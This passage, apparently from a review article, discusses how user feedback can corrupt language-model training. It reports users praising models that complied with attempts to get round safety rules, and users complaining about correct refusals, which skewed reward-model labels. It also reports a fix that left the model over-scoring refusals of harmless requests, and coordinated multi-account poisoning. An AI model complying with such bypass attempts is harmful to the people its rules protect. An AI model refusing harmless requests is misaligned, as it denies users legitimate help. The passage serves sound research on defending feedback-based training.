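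Some feedback is also deliberately misleading. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I prefer your answers to be unfiltered". They filtered some conversations and told GPT-4 to keep its preferred answers safe, but acknowledge that these measures aren't foolproof. Praise can be just as harmful. Liu and colleagues found that in one collection, many prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users praised the model when it complied.

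A small number of such messages can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 answers from WildChat, labelled according to how users had responded. They found 572 cases, about 0.3%, in which users had complained about a refusal that was correct. After they fixed these labels, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, fell from 97% to 72%, so the correction also made it score refusals too highly.

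Those users probably weren't trying to change the model, but an organised group could deliberately aim for the same effect. One defence is to limit how much data any single user contributes. This may also improve the model, since Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users with a few conversations each than from the same amount of data from ten users. But a limit per user does little against someone with hundreds of accounts, and a company that retrains every five hours has little time to notice those accounts.
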